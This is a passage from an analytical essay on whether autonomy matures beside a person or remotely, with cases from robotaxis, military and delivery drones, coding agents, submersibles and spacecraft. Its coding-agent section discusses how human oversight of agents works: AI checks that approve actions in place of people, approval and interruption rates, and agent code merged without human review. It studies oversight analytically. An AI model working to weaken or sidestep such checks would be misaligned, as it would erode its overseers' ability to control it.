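| Step | From driver assistance (Tesla) | From the empty seat (Google and Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic function | About 2020, with the first FSD customers | By 2010; on a desert course in 2005 |
| 2. Routine automatic use, with a person able to take over | 2022, when any North American buyer could have FSD | 2018, in a public service with safety drivers |
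| 3. Fallback withdrawn | 2026 in Robotaxis, not yet in private cars | 2020 |

Tesla's step 3 can't be dated to a single day, because it is unclear whether a monitor in a car behind can act in time. January is the earliest reasonable date, and by September the Cybercab had no manual controls for a monitor in the car to use.

Neither company went through a period of routine remote driving first, so the linear account fails here, as Mindell would expect. Tesla introduced remote control as it was withdrawing its monitors, to deal with cars that had got into difficulty. The evidence better fits the expectation that autonomy matures beside a person, since both companies kept somebody in the car until they trusted it. But in the cars that went driverless, that person was an employee hired for the purpose and working in a few chosen places. Owners who supervise their own cars have been at step 2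 since 2022.

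## Were remotely piloted drones a step towards autonomous ones?

Military drones are the best case for the linear account because, unlike robotaxis, they spent years in its remote stage. The US Air Force flew its Predator and Reaper drones from the ground for more than 20 years before one of them landed itself. But other drones had flown under programmed control since the 1960s, and at least one of those was only later given a view for a remote pilot.

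### Programmed first, steered later

The Lightning Bug, a small jet modified from a target drone, photographed China and North Vietnam between 1964 and 1975. According to HistoryNet, operators flew the target version entirely by remote control, and if it lost the signal it could fly straight until its fuel ran out. The reconnaissance version followed a route set before launch, and operators often took control only at the beginning and end of the flight. It flew 3,435 sorties, and the Air Force lost 544 aircraft, a loss rate no air force would accept for crewed aircraft.

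The Lightning Bug's main weakness was navigation. Its error was typically 3% of the distance flown, so after 200 miles it could be six miles off course. That mattered little at 50,000 feet, where the camera covered a wide strip. At low level, the drone had to pass within a mile of its target, and it photographed fewer than half of its planned targets. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) describes how, in June 1972, the Air Force put a television camera in the nose of one version so that an operator in another aircraft could see where the drone was going and correct its course. Remote control by sight was therefore added to make up for poor autonomy, whereas the linear account predicts that remote control comes first and autonomy follows.

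The D-21, a more ambitious drone of the same period, had no such remedy. It was designed to cross China at more than three times the speed of sound under fully autonomous control, then drop its film for collection. On its first mission, in November 1969, the guidance failed and the drone flew on until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia. None of its four missions produced a photograph.

### Two drones of the 1990s

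Satellite navigation largely solved the Lightning Bug's problem, and in the 1990s the United States developed two large reconnaissance drones that could use it. The Predator, which first flew in 1994, had a pilot in a ground cockpit with a joystick, rudder pedals and the view from a nose camera. The Global Hawk, which first flew in 1998, instead followed a programme from take-off to landing while its crew monitored it and operated its sensors. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, distinguishes aircraft that people fly from aircraft that they command, and the Predator was the only one of five American military drones with controls much like a cockpit's.

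The Predator had an autopilot, but it was awkward to use. The stick did nothing while the autopilot was on, and pilots had to go through four menus to switch it off, which took about seven seconds. Mindell says the Predator began as a plan for a fully autonomous aircraft, so its cockpit was a step away from autonomy.

The Global Hawk was highly automated, but people made most of its decisions before the flight. In the early years, planning a mission could begin 270 days ahead, and writing and checking the programme took three to five weeks. This moved the pilot's work to an office, where mistakes were harder to notice. After one landing, a Global Hawk tried to taxi at 155 knots and ran off the runway. The planning software inserted that speed between any two points that differed enough in height, and its developers hadn't foreseen that two points on the ground might do so (Williams, 2006,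 *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*). Either a pilot in the cockpit or a machine with even basic judgement about taxi speed would have caught the mistake.

### Flying through a delay

When a pilot controls a drone by satellite, the picture takes time to reach the pilot, and the pilot's response takes time to reach the drone. A traditional communications satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal travelling at the speed of light needs at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. Processing and ground networks add more delay. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a range of 0.25 to 1 second each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the round trip.

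A Predator flying at 70 knots covers 36 metres a second. With a two-second delay, it travels 72 metres before the pilot's response takes effect. On a normal three-degree approach it also sinks nearly four metres in that time, so a pilot who waits to raise the nose until the aircraft appears to be at the right height may already be too late.

The delay also makes steering unstable. Say a drone is four metres left of the runway's centre line and the pilot steers it right at two metres a second. If the picture of it reaching the line and the command to stop take two seconds in total to travel, the drone ends up four metres too far right. If the pilot corrects in the same way, it overshoots to the left by the same distance. Making a small correction and waiting to see the result works well at 20,000 feet, but not in the last seconds before touchdown. An onboard autopilot avoids most of this problem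 because it doesn't have to wait for a link.

The pilot's view is poor too. The Predator's nose camera had a 30-degree field of view, and Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded a wing in Afghanistan, told GCN (2009) that it was like looking through "a soda straw". The pilot also can't feel the aircraft move or hear the engine change. A sharper or wider picture requires more bandwidth, and drone video already needed a great deal of it. Baghal, in a paper for the Air Force's staff college, found that satellite capacity had not kept up with the sensors.

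The link can also fail altogether, so even a hand-flown drone needs some ability to fly alone. It normally has a plan for this, such as holding its height and following a set route until the signal returns. The FAA (2015), the American aviation regulator, described one drone that did so for about two minutes before its pilot regained control. When a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, lost contact over Afghanistan in September 2009 and failed to start its emergency plan, the Air Force shot it down.

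Some tasks need a faster response than a remote link allows, even when the link is working. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 250 metres a second, close a kilometre in two seconds. The US Navy therefore decided that collision avoidance on its Triton, a maritime relative of the Global Hawk, had to be on board and automatic, according to a speaker in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018).

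### Why the Army automated landings first

The Air Force dealt with link delay by stationing a second crew near the runway, although the delay makes a good case for automatic landing. This crew used a direct radio link with a range of about 100 nautical miles. They flew the takeoff by hand, then passed the aircraft to a crew in the United States, who controlled it by satellite during the mission and passed it back for landing.

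The US Army controlled its drones from inside the war zone, so delay was less of a problem, yet it automated landing first. One reason was its experience with the Hunter, an earlier drone that a soldier landed by eye with a hobbyist's control box. When the aircraft flew towards the soldier, the left and right controls were reversed from the soldier's point of view. Nearly half of the Hunter accidents that involved human factors included landing errors.

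The Army's next drone, the Shadow, landed by radar. A ground antenna tracked a transponder on the aircraft, and a computer sent it commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the Shadow too far off its path, the system sent it round to try again. By 2009 it had flown over 100,000 missions this way, its maker told GCN. Failures of the landing system were a factor in six of the 24 Shadow accidents that Williams counted up to April 2004. But the system let soldiers who weren't pilots operate the aircraft from menus.

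The Air Force gave the Predator to officers who had trained in ordinary aircraft, and they landed it by hand. About 15% of the accidents that had destroyed Predators happened during landing, and in 2009 a departing Pentagon official, John Young, publicly criticised the service for not following the Army. The Air Force may have kept landing by hand because it had bought an aircraft designed around a cockpit, needed as many as possible in the air at once, and had a working if expensive way to land them, rather than because pilots were protecting their own skill. Ehrhard looked for cases of pilots obstructing drones in the decades before the Predator and found none of any consequence. The Air Force also used trained pilots for the Global Hawk, which landed itself, so employing pilots did not require landing by hand.

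That arrangement became harder to sustain as the Air Force ran short of drone pilots. In July 2015 it agreed to adopt automatic landing, a decision that Aviation Week's *USAF Embraces U.S. Army Model Of Automated UAV Takeoff, Landing* linked to trouble training and keeping pilots. The manufacturer, General Atomics, said the equipment was ready. It had already supplied the Army with the Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that had made 20,000 automatic take-offs and landings by September 2013, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2013). But Congress had declined a request to pay for the Reaper's system from other accounts, so the Air Force had to wait for a later budget, ExecutiveBiz reported.

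A Reaper in Air Force service first landed itself in August 2018, according to ASDNews's *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018). In July 2021, a crew in Nevada used a satellite link to launch one from a base 55 miles away. By then the Air Force had another reason to want such takeoffs and landings, because it expected a well-armed enemy to attack its large bases and wanted to use many small ones. A visiting Reaper had needed about 55 people and a lot of equipment on the ground, but one that landed by satellite needed ten people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

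As of April 2023, the Air Force planned to end all hand-flown Reaper landings but had not set a date. Munguia (2023), in *SLR*, notes that most Reaper crews had never landed one, because specialists at the runway did it. The crew can still intervene during an automatic landing, but over a traditional satellite link they are probably more useful for ordering another attempt than for finishing a bad landing by hand.

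Two decades of remote piloting came before automatic landing on the Reaper, as the linear account predicts, but they don't seem to have been necessary. The Army and the Reaper's manufacturer had achieved automatic landing sooner without them. Better links could slow further automation by shortening the delay in remote control. A satellite 550 kilometres up adds only about four thousandths of a second each way, and General Atomics says that such satellites cut the delay enough for use in all phases of flight.

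### When the link is under attack

In Ukraine, both armies attack with small drones that a pilot flies by video. Many of these drones cost a few hundred dollars, and each destroys itself when it hits. Art Stout of the sensor company Teledyne FLIR told Inside Unmanned Systems that radio jamming "basically disables" a drone that needs an operator (*Taking the Burden Off the Operator*). The signal is usually weakest just before impact, because the drone drops behind trees and hills as it descends and the target may carry its own jammer.

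Terminal guidance automates this last stretch. The pilot flies until the target is visible and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone stores that part of the image, looks for the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre, so the attack continues even if the signal fails. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. That is plenty of time for a pilot with a good link to notice a civilian car and turn away, but nobody can if the link is lost. The weapon is still semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person selected the target.

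Autonomous guidance seems to make drones much more accurate. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that drones with autonomous guidance hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for those under manual control. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven manually controlled drones for each hit, but only one or two guided ones. The estimate comes from a war rather than a controlled trial, and some of the difference may be due to units saving the better equipment for their better pilots. But even a much smaller improvement would pay for a cheap camera and processor.

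Guided drones were still a small minority in 2025. Auterion, one of the larger suppliers, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the about 4.5 million piloted attack drones that the Ukrainian defence ministry planned to buy. Other companies were also supplying kits, but most pilots evidently still had to fly their drones all the way to the target.

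Fibre-optic cable solves the same problem while keeping a human pilot in control. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre behind it, often for 10 or 20 kilometres, and sends its video down the fibre instead of by radio. An enemy can't jam the signal or use it to locate the pilot, and the picture stays clear until impact. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The weight of the spool reduces how much explosive the drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. The fibre also limits the drone's range and movement, so these drones are of little use for long-range attacks or swarms.

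Jamming therefore pushes designers towards autonomy only where they can't protect the link at a reasonable price. In small drones, remote control came first and automation second, as the linear account says. But pilots gave up control of the last few hundred metres because they were losing contact there, which can happen long before a machine can judge what to hit as well as they can. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, long-range drones can drift off course, as the Lightning Bug did. Designers now correct the drift by matching the view from a downward-looking camera to a stored map.

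### Dogfights with a pilot aboard

Delay is an even greater handicap in close combat between fighters. Thirtyacre put 29 experienced fighter pilots in a simulator and secretly varied the link delay over 348 fights. A score of 1 meant the pilot was directly behind the enemy, and −1 meant the reverse. In fights that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406 on average, which could turn an even fight into a probable defeat. The pilots often stayed ahead only because their simulated aircraft could out-turn the enemy's.

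Thirtyacre expected AI to fly such fights eventually, but thought remotely piloted aircraft would probably see such combat first. Testing has instead used AI in a crewed aircraft. In December 2022 AI software began flying the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft, with safety pilots aboard. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, which ran the project, said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Having them aboard made it possible to try immature software on a real fighter, and the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights.

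In July 2023, AI software from this work flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, for three hours, after trials in simulators and on the X-62A. Like the history of the Sperry stabiliser, this supports the hypothesis that autonomy matures with a human present, at least for functions that are dangerous to test and that a person can quickly override.

The Air Force intends to use such software in drones that escort crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. A fighter pilot is too busy to steer a second aircraft by hand, so the pilot would assign the drone a task, such as searching an area ahead, and it would fly itself. People would still authorise the use of weapons.

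The human role has lasted longer than some expected. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested in 2014 that the Air Force's drones might no longer need pilots on the ground in five or ten years. Ten years later, Gordon (2024) reported in *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* that the service's leaders were still arguing for teams of people and machines.

### One supervisor, many parcels

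Delivery companies had a stronger commercial reason to skip remote piloting. If a delivery takes ten minutes and a pilot earns $40 an hour, flying each drone by hand adds nearly $7 to the cost of every parcel, while having one person supervise 20 drones adds about 33 cents. Zipline's aircraft have therefore flown their routes automatically from the start. Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent, also uses software to plan and fly its routes. Its supervisors don't steer the drones, but they watch many flights at once for trouble and can order a drone to return or land.

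American drone rules were written for something closer to a hobbyist flying by hand. The ordinary rule for small drones requires the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and fly only one at a time. Delivery companies have had to obtain waivers and exemptions to do otherwise, and regulators at first often wanted observers along the route to watch for other aircraft.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, but it had not finalised the rule by the end of that year. The rule would cover low-level flights, mostly below 400 feet, and replace many of the individual waivers. Companies would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole service, and flight coordinators to monitor the aircraft. Neither would need a pilot's licence, because the FAA expects the drones to fly themselves and take only simple commands. The FAA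 would thus allow small drones to operate with nobody able to fly them by hand if the automation failed, which it doesn't allow for airliners. A falling parcel drone can hurt someone, but it is far lighter than an airliner and has no passengers.

### Dating the three steps

The function is landing a large drone. For step 3, the fallback is a crew that could land it by hand.

| Step | Flown by hand first (Predator and Reaper) | Programmed from the start (Global Hawk) |
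|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic function | 2018 | 1998 |
| 2. Routine automatic use, with a person able to take over | During the early 2020s | Skipped |
| 3. Fallback withdrawn | Begun by 2023, on flights with no landing crew at the runway | On entering service, about 2001 |

The Predator flew first, but the Global Hawk was 20 years ahead of it. A remote crew still supervises both, so neither has reached step 3 if the crew's power to order another approach counts as a fallback.

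Small attack drones with terminal guidance go from remotely piloted to autonomous during a single flight. A remote pilot flies the drone most of the way but can no longer take over once the signal is lost, often with only seconds of flight left. Delivery drones and the Global Hawk both entered service with nobody in a position to fly them by hand.

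## Do coding agents become autonomous beside the developer or in the cloud?

A coding agent counts here as working "beside" the developer if the developer is watching it, even when it runs on a distant machine, because developers are little affected by the link delay, jamming and poor view that a drone's remote pilot has to cope with. Coding tools first completed programmers' lines of code, then worked while programmers watched, and now often work alone. This is roughly what we would expect if autonomy matures beside a person. But one company offered an unattended agent before attended ones were widely used.

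### One change, made three ways

Suppose a website that stores passwords for its users shows only "failed to save" when a password is too long, and a developer wants a clearer message.

With code completion, which GitHub introduced in Copilot in 2021, the developer does nearly everything. They find the right file and start typing a line that checks the password's length. Copilot predicts the rest of the line, and the developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. The developer then runs the website to see whether the message appears.

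In an attended session, the developer describes the problem in a sentence. The agent searches the project for the old message, reads the surrounding code, edits it and asks to run the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. The developer can stop it at any point, for example if it changes the length limit instead of the message.

An unattended agent takes the same request and works on a cloud machine. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, showed almost exactly this task in *Cursor's Third Era*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast. After changing the code, the agent had to trigger the error to test the change. It opened the browser's developer tools, ran a short script that filled the box with 5,000 copies of the letter A, pressed save and took a screenshot of the new message. Such an agent finishes by opening a pull request, a proposed change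 that people can read and then merge into the main code or reject.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, completion is at about level 4, because the computer selects an action that the human may or may not use. The unattended agent is at about level 7, because it does the job and then tells the human.

### Devin and the bots before it

Cursor went through these stages in order. According to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026), Cursor had 2.5 times as many completion users as agent users in March 2025, and about a year later it had twice as many agent users as completion users.

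In 2024 Cognition, another American company, presented Devin as an autonomous co-worker that would take a task away and return with the result. Attended command-line agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, spread only in 2025. Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE* notes that Devin later gained an editor, while Cursor began as an editor and gained agents. Devin's history fits the pattern Mindell describes, in which engineers plan for full autonomy and later put human controls back in.

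Simpler programs had been working unattended for years. Most software depends on libraries that other people maintain, and since about 2017 bots such as Dependabot and Renovate have kept a project's copies up to date. When a library has a newer version, the bot changes the version number in the project and opens a pull request. Some teams let the bot merge the change automatically if the tests pass, without anyone reviewing it.

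These bots follow fixed rules on a very narrow task, like an airport shuttle on an enclosed track, so they are automatic but not autonomous. Devin was new because it worked unattended on tasks that nobody had specified step by step.

### How long do people leave an agent alone?

The most detailed evidence on attended sessions comes from a vendor. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used an automated tool to analyse Claude Code sessions without reading them. They measured how long each "turn" lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. They also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

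The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

These long turns were so rare that, if spread evenly, they would have appeared in only about one in 250 four-turn sessions. The growth continued smoothly as new models came out, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks.

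People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because approving and interrupting are two ways of keeping control. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs and so seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent, which is plausible, but not every interruption was a correction. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck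 or doing too much.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of experience from differences between users. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn off approvals from the start. Claude Code also asked about every action by default, so some of the change was probably just people finding the setting.

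The study has other limits. It covers one company's models, and Claude itself did much of the classifying. A turn's length doesn't show whether anybody was watching, so some of the 45-minute turns may have run while the developer was away. A faster model also shortens turns without being less autonomous.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted decisions instead of minutes. In about 400,000 attended sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took around ten actions per instruction. So agents were already largely autonomous while a person was at the keyboard. The follow-up excluded unattended use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity.

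### When a program gives the approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user has chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a separate AI check reviews each action instead of a person, and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve each action. In late October Anthropic announced that it would extend the same default to most of its other Claude apps.

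With this change, a checking program approves each action instead of the user, who can still stop it. That moves the user from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and makes them the fallback for the program, much as a sailor is for Phalanx in automatic mode.

For many users the change was smaller than it sounds, because a quarter of attended sessions already began in a mode that skipped permission checks, and users approved 97% of the requests they did see. Anthropic also justified the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, in which its program caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It also found that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the keenest users were probably the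 first to turn it on.

Auto mode also makes it easier for developers to leave an agent working while they are away. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses it to run research agents overnight and has finished pull requests to review in the morning. A tool designed for attended sessions can thus run unattended without changes to its software or settings.

### Cloud agents at Cursor

Cursor launched cloud agents in June 2025. At first they usually ran on machines that weren't set up for the project, so they couldn't run the code they wrote, and Cursor's own engineers used them for little more than wording changes. The company then gave each agent a full working computer where it could test its changes.

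In December 2025, cloud agents wrote about one in ten of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its main code. In February 2026, Nelle and Robbins, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, put the share at more than 30%. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, cited 35% when he declared a "third era" of software development, in which fleets of agents work on their own. The share had passed 40% by about the middle of 2026, according to Ma, in *What we’ve learned building cloud agents*, and later reached more than half, according to Hogan and Saripalli, in *How we set up our cloud agent environment*.

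All of these figures come from Cursor and describe its own engineers, who use the company's product on code they have reorganised to suit it. Like Waymo's early miles in suburban Phoenix, the figures show what is possible in favourable conditions.

Cursor's engineers Hogan and Saripalli credit the increase to the agents' working environment, especially a single simple tool for starting all the company's services, which replaced many commands that the agents kept getting wrong. In the podcast interview, they also credited better models. These reasons have little to do with people gradually learning to trust an agent by watching it, but Anthropic's smooth curve suggests that this habit matters more. The explanations are compatible, because a developer's willingness to leave an agent alone and the agent's ability to finish the job can both limit how much it does.

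Designers also have a reason to make an agent more autonomous when it works alone. Ma explains that Cursor instructs its cloud agents to act more independently than local ones, because a developer soon notices a local agent waiting for permission, while a cloud agent might wait for hours. Drone designers face the same problem when a drone loses its link, except that the drone can't simply stop and wait.

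Cursor's figures for June 2026 show that people still give cloud agents a lot of direction remotely. About a third of cloud conversations with a single instruction led to a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests merged. Of conversations with 12 or more instructions, over four-fifths led to a pull request, and 59% of those merged. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of conversations that ended in a merged change, which was about 22% for the shortest and at least 47% for the longest. Some of the short conversations were probably only questions, and people are more likely to persist with work they care about. But if the figures are roughly right, a cloud agent is much more likely to finish something useful when somebody keeps coming back to it.

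Developers can also run several agents at once, which raises the supervision ratio. In Cursor's most engaged group of users, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles of engagement. They may still have supervised only one agent most of the time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, also based on a vendor's data, found that even people who sometimes ran several agents spent over 80% of their active time on just one.

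### Does anyone read the result?

Outsiders can count coding agents' pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, because many agents mark their work. By this measure, their use has grown rapidly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) described a research dataset of 456,000 agent pull requests in July 2025, and the dataset had grown to 932,791 when *AIDev* (2026) described it. Pull requests marked by Claude Code alone rose from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million a week in late November 2026, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026).

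The share of all public pull requests that carry an agent's mark is less certain. Amplifying found 17.8% in its latest sample, but its *Agent Trends* had reported 32.5% in late September. The samples are small, and marks can disappear when a company changes its software.

More importantly, readers usually can't tell from a mark whether anyone was watching the agent. Claude Code's 1.9 million a week include both attended and unattended work, in unknown proportions. The counts for OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Devin, which total about 400,000 a week, mostly cover agents working in the cloud. So unattended agents are common, but there isn't enough public data to tell whether they do more work than attended ones.

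*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular projects and found that only 15.9% showed any human participation in review. The rest had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. But the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), and about 65% came from a single product, Codex, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). They also include proposals that nobody merged. The true share that people looked at must be higher than 15.9%, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

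Amplifying looked only at merged changes in projects owned by organisations or with at least a small public following. Of 268 changes merged in late July or August 2026, 44% had a human reviewer other than the author, with a sampling error of about six points. The company says in its summary that "most" merged agent work still goes through a human, but by its own count 56% had no such reviewer.

That 56% doesn't mean that nobody read the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) distinguishes review by any human from review by someone other than the change's author. A developer who asks an agent for work counts as an independent reviewer if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, but not if it uses the developer's account. This may partly explain why nearly all changes by Copilot's agent had a human reviewer, while most changes by Codex and Devin had none.

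In a separate sample of Cursor's agent work, Amplifying found that the median change with a human reviewer took about 11 hours to merge, while the median change without one took about 17 minutes. A person could read a small change carefully in 17 minutes, but some projects merge agents' work automatically, with no time set aside for reading.

Programs are taking over code review too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents. Cursor now sells tools for building agents that assess how risky a change is, send it to the right team and approve it, according to Releasebot's *Cursor Updates & Release Notes*.

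### Can a reviewer take over in time?

Whether a reviewer counts as a fallback depends on when the harm would happen. A mistake in the new error message harms nobody while it sits in a pull request, so the reviewer can still reject it in time a week later. A person who reads the code before it merges is therefore a fallback for faults in the finished code, and has much longer to act than someone supervising a car or an aircraft.

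The reviewer can't prevent harm that the agent does before the review, such as sending a password to a public website. To reduce this risk, Cursor restricts which sites its cloud agents can reach and hides secrets from the agents. These protections depend on engineers having foreseen the danger.

Even for finished code, a reviewer may be a weaker fallback than someone who watched the agent work. The reviewer sees only the outcome and perhaps a video of it working, not the approaches the agent tried and abandoned. One of the Cursor engineers said in the podcast interview that a video is an easier place to start than a huge list of changes but not a substitute for reviewing the code. Hogan and Saripalli write that for many tasks engineers can now merge and release a cloud agent's work without running it on their own machines.

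A team can usually undo a faulty change after merging it, but users may already have run into the problem. If a project merges and releases agents' changes automatically, nobody can stop a bad one before it reaches users.

### Dating the three steps

The function is making a requested change to software, from reading the request to producing finished and tested code.

| Step | Beside the developer (Claude Code, Cursor's editor) | In the cloud (Devin, Cursor's cloud agents) |
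|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic function | By early 2025 | 2024 |
| 2. Routine automatic use, with a person able to take over | 2025 | Mostly skipped, though users can look in |
| 3. Fallback withdrawn | By 2026, in sessions left running overnight | From 2024 for the agent's actions; by 2026 for the finished code, where projects merge it automatically |

Unattended agents came first by a few months, a small lead compared with decades in some of the other cases. The lead may reflect the order in which companies launched products more than what the agents could do, since both kinds run on the same sort of model and improve when it does. Attended use then spread quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 used coding agents at work at least once a week, but it doesn't separate local agents from cloud ones,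 and JetBrains sells such tools itself.

The linear account explains little about coding agents, which needed no separate stage of remote control. The idea that autonomy matures beside a person fits Cursor better than Devin. Neither idea accounts for how easily a developer can now switch between working beside an agent and leaving it to run alone during a task. InfoQ reports that a developer using Cursor can send a running session to the cloud before going offline and bring it back later to edit by hand.

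## Do submersibles, spacecraft, trains and mine trucks show the same order?

Guns, aircraft, cars, drones and coding agents are only five cases, and anyone could pick five that suit their theory. Mindell formed his views partly by building underwater vehicles and studying spacecraft, so those cases should support them. Trains and trucks have run without drivers in metros and mines for years, which should support his critics.

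### Talking through seawater

Crewed, remote and autonomous deep-sea vehicles appeared within a few years of one another. Alvin, a submersible that carries a pilot and two scientists, entered service in 1964 and was still diving in the 2020s. In 1966 the US Navy used CURV, a remotely controlled vehicle on a cable, to help recover a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain. The University of Washington was by then developing SPURV, which swam without a cable and could hold a set depth by itself. These vehicles already didn't fit the sequence from crewed to remote to autonomous that Mindell and his colleagues expected in the late 1980s.

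A cable carries power and live video, but it ties the vehicle to a ship. Without a cable, the vehicle has to communicate by sound, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message from 4,000 metres down takes 2.7 seconds to reach the ship, and the reply takes just as long. Water also absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones, so a long-range link has to use a narrow band of low frequencies, which can't carry much data. Echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal further. At ten bits a second, a 100-bit message with the vehicle's position and battery charge takes ten seconds, and a one-megabyte photograph would take more than nine days.

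Nobody can steer over such a link, but it is still useful. Mindell says his team built vehicles to go off on their own, then found that they could communicate more than expected. In *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, he told Guarino that people stayed in touch, "even if it's only a few bits per second". If a vehicle has found nothing, for example, a short message could send it to a new search area. The sender improves the mission but is not a fallback, since the vehicle must still avoid the seabed by itself. Mindell is probably right that a little communication makes these vehicles more useful, but they had reached step 3 anyway.

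### In space, the automation came first

When the Soviet Union and the United States designed their first crewed spacecraft, neither knew whether a person could function in orbit, and both already had automatic guidance from uncrewed craft, according to *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* (1998). Vostok and Mercury were therefore fully automatic and flew without a crew first. The Americans gave their astronauts much more to do. Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program* lists 56 switches on Mercury's instrument panel and four on Vostok's. Soviet engineers put a combination lock on Yuri Gagarin's manual re-entry controls and left the combination on board in a sealed envelope.

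Soviet designers explained that their more powerful rockets could lift spare sets of automatic equipment. Gerovitch objects that they could have used the extra capacity for better manual controls. He describes years of argument among engineers, cosmonauts and officials, with results that varied by project. The Soviet lunar ships were designed to give their crews far more control than the Soyuz of the same years. General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, complained in his diary that trying to automate Soyuz fully had put the country two or three years behind.

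Apollo's computer could have landed astronauts on the Moon automatically, but every crew chose to share the work with it. The astronaut tilted the craft to steer and clicked a switch to change its descent rate by one foot per second, while the computer controlled the engine. NASA rejected fully manual control because simulations showed it was too much work. It later deleted the unused automatic program to save memory. Ragsdale, in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, thinks the automatic program would probably have crashed Apollo 11, which was about four miles off course and approaching a crater surrounded by car-sized boulders.

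Uncrewed American Surveyor probes began landing themselves on the Moon in 1966, three years before Apollo 11. Two of the seven failed, a rate NASA could accept only without a crew, and none could look for safer ground on the way down. In 2021, however, the spacecraft carrying the Perseverance rover to Mars compared camera images with a stored map and picked a safe landing spot by itself.

The Space Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, but no crew used it all the way to touchdown in 135 flights. On the third flight, the system flew the Shuttle down to about 125 feet, and the Shuttle oscillated severely when the pilot took over. The Soviet Buran, which looked much like the Shuttle, made its only orbital flight with nobody aboard. On 15 November 1988 it circled the Earth twice and landed automatically, according to ESA's *1988 launch of Soviet Buran shuttle* (2021). It touched down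 within three metres of the runway's centre line despite a 34 mph crosswind, daviddarling.info reports.

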